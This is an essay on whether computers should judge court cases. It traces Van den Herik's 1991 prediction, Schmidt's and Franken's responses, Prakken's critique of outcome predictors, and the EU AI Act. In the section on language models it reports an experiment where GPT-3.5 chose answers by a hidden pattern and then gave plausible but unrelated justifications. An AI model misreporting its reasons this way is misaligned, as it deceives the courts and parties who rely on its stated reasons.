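Schmidt tested the prediction about institutions against Van den Herik's own field, computer chess. Ten years after Deep Blue's victory, good programs were affordable, but they had not displaced chess between people at any level, because people play for pleasure and can't delegate that to a machine.

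This is a good counterexample to the idea that better machines always take over, but it transfers poorly to courts because few people go to court for enjoyment. Most want a decision, and many might accept one from any source that is quick, cheap and fair. A closer parallel in Schmidt's essay is the Dutch Mulder Act, which in the 1990s moved lighter traffic offences from judges to an automatic administrative process because the number of cases was clogging up the legal system. According to Schmidt, this was done for economic reasons, not because a computer had given three months of flawless advice.

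American judges have begun to use AI, but cautiously. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey sent to 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Practice Source's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* reports that 61.6% of respondents use at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 5.4% use one daily and 38.4% never use one.

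The use of AI in judging also meets open resistance. After a district judge told the *Wall Street Journal* that he used AI as an adjunct in an election case, a federal appeals court quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more, without always admitting it. He thinks AI could spread first in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association has already developed a platform. Volokh had also suggested trying out AI judges in arbitration.

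A judge who has found the computer's advice sound for three months may stop checking it. The computer would then be deciding cases that the judge merely signs, which would partly fulfil Van den Herik's prediction. It would also spoil the test, because a judge's agreement is evidence that the advice is sound only if the judge forms a view before seeing it. Volokh would promote AI staff attorneys to decision-makers once their drafts consistently persuade judges. His plan has the same weakness, since judges may also accept more drafts because they read them less carefully.

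### What a community gets from its courts

Van den Herik left open whether computers should judge cases if they can. Schmidt took up this question in his 2007 essay. He began by asking why judges should adjudicate, a question he had never heard in more than 35 years in law.

His answer adapts an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets are so efficient. Coase's explanation was that organizing work inside a firm can cost less than finding and negotiating a separate deal for every task. Schmidt generalized this to any organization, including a court system. It is legitimate as long as the community gets more out of it than it puts in:

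legitimacy = f(R) − g(I)

R stands for the returns and I for the investments, and f and g are the ways a particular community adds them up. If the result is negative, the organization loses its legitimacy. The values need not be financial. Schmidt had never needed a court himself, but he paid taxes for the courts, refrained from unlawful acts and accepted judges' authority. In return, he lived in a stable society.

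The same calculation applies separately to an organization's executives, staff and public, and a negative result for any of these groups is enough to undermine the organization. A cheap and fast court system could be worth having overall and still lose the support of the people who appear before it.

Schmidt holds that an argument refutes the case for computer judges if it shows that replacing judges with computers necessarily makes one of these sums negative. This test is very hard for opponents to meet, because they must rule out every possible arrangement, while supporters never have to show that any sum is positive. Nobody can calculate the sums, because f and g are unspecified. The model is useful mainly for sorting objections.

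### Schmidt's four objections

The obvious objection is that computer judges are against the law. Dutch law requires prospective judges to provide an affidavit of decent behaviour, which implies that they must be human. Schmidt replied that laws change. His reply leaves open what the law should be, but it also means that flawless advice can't make a computer a judge until the legislature acts. The legislature's opinion therefore matters, even though the computer's and the judge's may not. Volokh likewise expects that the United States would have to amend its federal and state constitutions. Paar (2026) thinks more fundamental changes would be needed, both to the judiciary's role in democratic societies and to law itself.

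Others object that computers have no morality and so cannot guard the rule of law. Schmidt answered with ten conditions for a minimally decent legal system. He took eight from Fuller and added the separation of powers and effective feedback between the system and the people subject to it. Only five of the ten concern judges, and three of those come down to applying rules consistently: no abuse of retroactive rules, no contradictions, and no gap between the rules and their administration. He considered computers superior on these three. He thought good design could ensure the separation of powers, and he ranked accurate feedback above empathy. His point about consistency is convincing for pension ages, but people may disagree about what it means to apply a vague norm such as "suitable work" consistently.

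A harder objection is that the values in Schmidt's sums have no common unit. Nobody knows how much security makes up for a given loss of freedom, so nobody can program the trade-off. Schmidt agreed that there was no common unit, but he set the objection aside because his essay assumed that computers would one day outperform judges, which would mean researchers had found a common unit or a way to do without one.

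A final philosophical objection is that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, which a computer would seem to do when it turns knowledge about the world into rulings. Schmidt replied that human judges would have the same problem, and that judging hardly ever involves strict derivation anyway. People asked to grade the statesmanship of the prime minister and the opposition leader from 1 to 10 will do it within seconds, without knowing what scale they are using. This answers the logical objection well, but does less to explain why a community should accept a computer's opinion on such matters, when until now it has given the freedom to judge this way to people it trusts.

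Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that computers would perform better than human judges. Schmidt used it to answer both the objection about incommensurable values and the worry that nobody can foresee which changes in the law a system will have to absorb. He was open about this, and the assumption is fair in an essay about what should happen if computers can judge. But "better than human judges" presupposes a measure of good judging. As the war crimes experiment shows, a formalist and an admirer of experienced judges would choose different measures, and each could reject the other's claim that the computer judged better.

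### Predictable cases

Schmidt found no compelling argument against letting computers judge once they consistently outperform people, though he admitted that there might be better objections than the four he had tried. He also concluded that computers ought to adjudicate "as of now" in areas where outcomes are predictable, because a decision that departs from a predictable outcome is probably a bad one.

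One of his own examples counts against this. He recalls that the United States introduced strict sentencing guidelines in 1986, after statistics showed that judges consistently discriminated against Black defendants. Those sentences were predictable to that extent, and a program that learned to predict them would have discriminated too. A court would have to check that a pattern is both stable and just. Someone must also decide which cases are predictable, and a case like the memorial truck can look easy at first.

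### Procedure and reasons

Good outcomes may not be enough either. The lawyer in Verheij's 2007 dialogue points out that a court must also follow its procedures acceptably. If a judge refuses to hear one of the parties, the ruling is defective even if it is right. Three months of advice to a judge would not test whether a computer can conduct a hearing.

The same goes for reasons. Verheij's 2021 dialogue cites the European Court of Human Rights, which found a violation in 18 of 23 cases in February 2021. Somebody who always answered "violation" would have been right 78% of the time, while an AI system that had made the news got only 14 right, or 61%. In a month when the court found only violations, that person would have a perfect score and still be useless as a judge. Prakken, too, distinguishes between predicting a decision and making one.

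Volokh accepts part of this, since he expects AI judges to write opinions that explain their decisions. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that no such system could meet the standard. Even if it accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its output would come from correlations in legal texts rather than from the kind of rationale that makes a judicial decision valid. Posner similarly worries that the plausible legal arguments language models produce may not drive their decisions.

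But Posner also says that human judges publish an official account of their decisions that differs from how they actually decide. If hidden motives disqualify a computer, they should disqualify many judges too. A losing party can attack the stated reasons on appeal, whether a judge or a computer wrote them.

Reasons also let people predict how the court will decide the next case. A computer's reasons can't do this if they have no connection with its decisions. One can test for a connection without looking inside the machine, by changing the fact cited as decisive in the opinion, submitting the case again, and seeing whether the decision changes.

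## How did Dutch lawyers and AI researchers respond, then and since?

The lecture filled the hall, and people in two more rooms watched by video. According to Van den Herik, the Dutch computing pioneer Wim van der Poel called the title a brilliant find and did not need it explained. This encouraged Van den Herik, because many people thought otherwise. Some professors in the audience had doubts. After the applause, Ferry Feldbrugge asked his neighbour Peter Kooijmans, "Whom have we appointed now?" Kooijmans, later a judge at the International Court of Justice, replied that it would be fine because he knew the man. The next day *De Telegraaf* gave the news three quarters of its front page and *de Volkskrant* a quarter.

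Van den Herik gave this account thirty years later, and he heard about the professors' exchange from Kooijmans. A limited search did not find either newspaper report or any independent review from 1991 or 1992. The only press item it found from that June is *Rechtsprekende computers*, which van den Herik wrote himself.

Schmidt recalled in 2007 that critics had feverishly attacked Van den Herik for daring to raise the question, rather than contesting his arguments. Schmidt was sympathetic to Van den Herik and was writing in a volume for his sixtieth birthday. But if Schmidt is right, that would help explain why detailed rebuttals are hard to find.

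### Franken's disagreement

The closest thing to a contemporary reply is an essay that Van den Herik wrote with his Leiden colleague Hans Franken. "Computers in hoger beroep" ("Computers on appeal") appeared in May 1992 in the *Technologie en recht* issue of Justitiele Verkenningen, a journal linked to the Ministry of Justice. The two openly disagreed. Van den Herik had great faith in what computers can do, while Franken held that doing justice is human work.

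They quoted one of the lecture's conclusions, that computers can judge cases "in assigned subareas of the law", a much narrower claim than the prediction that computers will eventually judge better than people. The essay listed thirteen such areas, from child and spousal maintenance to environmental law, and programs for seven were already on sale. Franken and Van den Herik expected lawyers to object that these areas were tiny and mostly involved arithmetic. The two partly agreed, but pointed out that even maintenance cases require interpreting vague terms.

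Their conclusion raised a more serious difficulty. A program can take over a subarea only if somebody can separate it from the rest of the world, which they thought was impossible. Inheritance law, for example, looks easy to write as rules, but new reproductive techniques might force the legislature to change them. They thought one could show the same for every subarea. This seriously weakens the lecture's conclusion about "assigned subareas", which Van den Herik had drawn only a year earlier. The essay instead used the point to argue that a computer's decision would never need to be final, since there would always be grounds for a further appeal.

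For the time being, both men wanted computers only to support decisions. They said this did not differ in principle from the view of the justice minister, Ernst Hirsch Ballin, that computers should advise at most. They cited his opening speech at the JURIX conference of December 1990, six months before the lecture. But Van den Herik still held to his three-month criterion, which was repeated in the essay.

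One of their analogies supports him. If Garry Kasparov and an ordinary strong club player teamed up against two other grandmasters, Kasparov would probably ignore his partner's suggestions when the position became wild, and he would be right to. They also asked whether a pilot should still be able to overrule a program that flew aircraft far more safely than any pilot. An Airbus had crashed in France that January, and they concluded that pilots had to keep their responsibility for now. They left open whether this would always be so, and asked the same question about judges.

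The analogy works for chess and aviation because everyone can see who wins and which planes crash. Court rulings have no such visible measure of success, so when a judge overrules a program, observers may never agree whether the judge made a mistake or corrected one.

Franken and Van den Herik also saw that permission to use a computer could become a duty. If a doctor can be liable for not consulting a medical expert system, a judge might one day have to consult a good legal one. But people can get around even a good system. According to the essay, officials at a social service who disliked the prescribed model deliberately entered false data. They were still using their own discretion, but in the data entry, where it was harder to see than in the decision.

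### Little help to a builder

Wim Voermans, a constitutional lawyer then working in Tilburg, read the lecture in 1991 because the Ministry of Justice was paying him to find out whether computers could help draft legislation. Voermans (2010) recalls in *Computers kunnen er niks van!* that the lecture and Schmidt's thesis were fine books and good for discussion but did not really help him. An article about a drafting system in Florence did help, and he read it in Italian with a dictionary and his school Latin.

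This complaint is hardly fair to the lecture, which was about judging cases. Voermans's later experience is more relevant. In 1994 his team finished LEDA, a system that guided government lawyers through the official drafting instructions and checked their texts against them. The ministry kept working on it well into the 1990s, but only a public version survived, which was little more than a database of the instructions. Similar systems in Belgium, Italy and Tasmania seem to have fared no better.

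Voermans wondered whether LEDA had come too early, had ignored the ministries' existing computers, or had clashed with their office culture. Senior officials were used to dictating to typists and feared having to type their own letters. One director reportedly waved his mouse in the air and concluded that his new computer was broken. Voermans came to believe that technology does not impose solutions by itself, because people decide whether to use or resist it. That counts against Van den Herik's criterion, under which the computer becomes the judge regardless of what human judges think of it.

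The courts did adopt computers in these years, but mainly for administration. Schmidt, in *Expertsystemen & juridische informatisering*, cites a 1993 overview that found automation in every area of the courts' work. Three information systems for adjudication were running and eleven were in development, but there were hardly any expert systems. Around 1996 Schmidt thought the term "expert system" was outdated, although he expected the techniques to survive as parts of larger networks.

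### From 2984 to 2030

Van den Herik went on making forecasts, with very different dates:

| When he made it | Date | What he expected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2984, tentatively | Computers judge better than human judges | Schmidt |
| September 2016 | Already happening | Judges follow the computer in maintenance cases | Beuving |
| September 2016 | 2080, or perhaps a century later | Computers are smarter than people | Beuving |
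| October 2016 | 2030 | Computers decide legal cases | Prakken |
| 2021 | In about eighty years | There are AI judges | BNVKI |

Some of Van den Herik's forecasts have different dates because they are about different events. The 2030 forecast, which Prakken quotes from the Dutch legal magazine *Mr.*, is the hardest to interpret. If a computer "decides" a case whenever a judge adopts the sum it has calculated, the forecast had already come true when he made it. If the forecast means a court without a human judge, he had postponed the date by some seventy years by 2021. Everyone could see that his chess forecast had come true because it specified an opponent and a deadline, but his legal forecasts are too loose to check that way.

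In 2021 he also told the BNVKI that he could not predict whether computers would replace judges, because society and government would decide whether to accept them, a condition that was not part of the three-month criterion. In 2020, Leiden University had reported his view that computers could help clear the courts' backlog under human supervision. So he remained confident in computers' future abilities but had become more cautious about how courts should use them.

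### Predicting a ruling is not justifying one

In 2018, Prakken responded to the 2030 forecast in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal. He was also responding to a claim in the newspaper *NRC* that big data could replace the judge, and to a suggestion by Frits Bakker, the president of the Dutch Council for the Judiciary, to automate routine cases. Prakken thought much of the excitement came from confusing predicting a decision with making one.

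Prakken's main example was a system that Aletras and colleagues published in 2016. It predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation of the human rights convention, and it was right in 79% of cases. The system counted how often certain words occurred in the court's past judgments and related these counts to the outcomes. To handle a new case, it needed much of the judgment's text, including the court's summary of the facts and a good part of its reasoning, so it was "predicting" the end of a document that the court had largely written. Prakken suspected that a lawyer who read the same text would do better, perhaps reaching 100%.

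A score of 79% was also unimpressive for a yes-or-no question. Tossing a coin would score 50%, and Prakken found that the court had ruled there was a violation in 84% of such cases, so always answering "violation" would have beaten the system.

The comparison needs care because Aletras and colleagues used equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and on that set the constant answer scores only 50%. If the system is equally accurate on both kinds of case, we can compare the two on 100 cases in the court's usual proportions, 84 violations and 16 non-violations. The constant answer gets 84 right but misses every non-violation. The system gets only about 79 right, but these include about 13 of the 16 non-violations, so it has learned something about the cases.

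Always giving the same answer also scored higher than the other system in Verheij's check of February 2021, but this is weaker evidence. The check covered only 23 cases, so the system's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

Prakken's main argument is that a judge has to justify a decision. The system's only justification would be that certain words had occurred a certain number of times and that such judgments usually end in a violation. Another system predicted 70% of the US Supreme Court's decisions from data such as the judges' political preferences. Its justification would be that most of the judges are Republican and over 60. No court could publish either as its reasons, even if the predictions were always right.

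In his inaugural lecture at Utrecht, *Kunnen computers juridisch argumenteren?*, Prakken (2024) gives a sharper example. Suppose a judge suspends the sentences of defendants who would lose their jobs if they went to prison. Employment correlates with address, so a program trained to predict the judge's decisions may learn to use the address instead. One defendant would then go to prison because he lives in the Schilderswijk, a poor part of The Hague, while his co-defendant would get a suspended sentence because he lives in wealthy Wassenaar. Deciding by address would be unacceptable even if the predictions were accurate.

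This is a convincing argument against using outcome predictors as judges. It is weaker against Van den Herik's wider position, because he and Franken wrote in 1992 that courts may demand better reasons from a program than from a human judge. The method Van den Herik favoured in 2020, searching for comparable cases, is also close to the case-based systems that Prakken thinks can give proper reasons. In 2018, he and Prakken disagreed mainly over how soon such systems would work outside the laboratory.

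Prakken was sceptical even about Bakker's routine cases. He thought a case could be fully automated only if a computer could establish the facts by itself and nobody had to interpret them legally. Speeding cases can meet both conditions, but a complaint about internet fraud usually does not, because somebody has to decide whether the seller used "cunning tricks", the law's term. The victim lacks the expertise to decide this, and a party's lawyer cannot do it without becoming part of the court. A program would have to work it out from the victim's own words, which was still too difficult in 2018.

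### Prakken on language models

By 2024, researchers in Utrecht had solved part of that problem with a tool for the Dutch police, who receive tens of thousands of reports of online fraud a year. The tool extracts the facts from what a victim types, builds arguments for and against fraud from explicit rules, and advises whether to file a report. For example, an undelivered product counts towards fraud, and a recognized quality mark on the web shop counts against it. The tool avoids the problem of proof because the police check the facts later.

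Large language models could by then write legal arguments on almost any subject, but Prakken did not trust them. He cited experiments in which GPT-3.5 invented legal information in 69% of its answers and GPT-4 in 43%. Commercial legal research tools, which combine a language model with a search engine, still did so in 17% to 33% of their answers. When Prakken asked ChatGPT who had supervised his doctoral thesis, it wrongly named Van den Herik.

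He also worried about the reasons these models give. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 was given a series of multiple-choice questions to which the right answer was always A. It then tended to choose A even when B was right, and gave a plausible argument about the content of the question, but that argument had nothing to do with why it had chosen A. A judgment written this way would look much better than a word count, but it would have the same defect, which would be harder to notice.

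Prakken concluded that language models were suitable at most for tasks such as translating and summarizing, and not yet for substantive legal reasoning, especially in court. He proposed a hybrid in which a knowledge system with explicit rules does the reasoning and a language model translates between the user's words and the system's formal language. He acknowledged that language models might eventually become reliable enough on their own.

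His caution about the quality of legal answers now looks dated. The models in those experiments are several generations old, and newer ones did well in the contract law comparison by Salinas and colleagues and in Posner's choice-of-law experiment. The objection that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer still stands, because neither result shows otherwise.

### Dutch courts and the AI Act

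The clearest use of computers in Dutch judging is still calculating sums of money. In his opinion piece *Rechtspraak liever kunstmatige intelligentie dan het willekeurige maatwerk van menselijke rechters*, Jaspers explains that a computed amount of maintenance or damages is only advice, but a judge who departs from it has to explain this to at least one of the parties. He suspects that judges now hardly ever depart from it, though he gives no figures. He would like AI to do more of the judging, but concludes that little has so far come of Van den Herik's prediction.

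This arrangement closely resembles one that Franken and Van den Herik proposed in 1992 for minor offences. The system would apply the sentencing guideline, and the judge could depart from it if they gave reasons. Franken and Van den Herik hoped this would reduce the large differences between sentences for similar offences.

Judges have also begun to use general chatbots. In a 2024 ruling that Prakken cites, a judge at the Gelderland district court estimated the average lifespan of solar panels "partly with the help of ChatGPT". The lifespan is a question of fact, not law, but an error in it can still change how much one party owes the other.

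The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. Such systems must meet requirements for transparency and human oversight, among others. Purely administrative tools, such as those for anonymizing judgments, fall outside this category. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain a human activity. Hirsch Ballin had made essentially the same point at the JURIX conference in 1990.

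The category depends on a system's intended use, so it may not cover a general chatbot that a judge consults about solar panels. Under the Act as adopted, the high-risk requirements were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category, to December 2027 at the latest.
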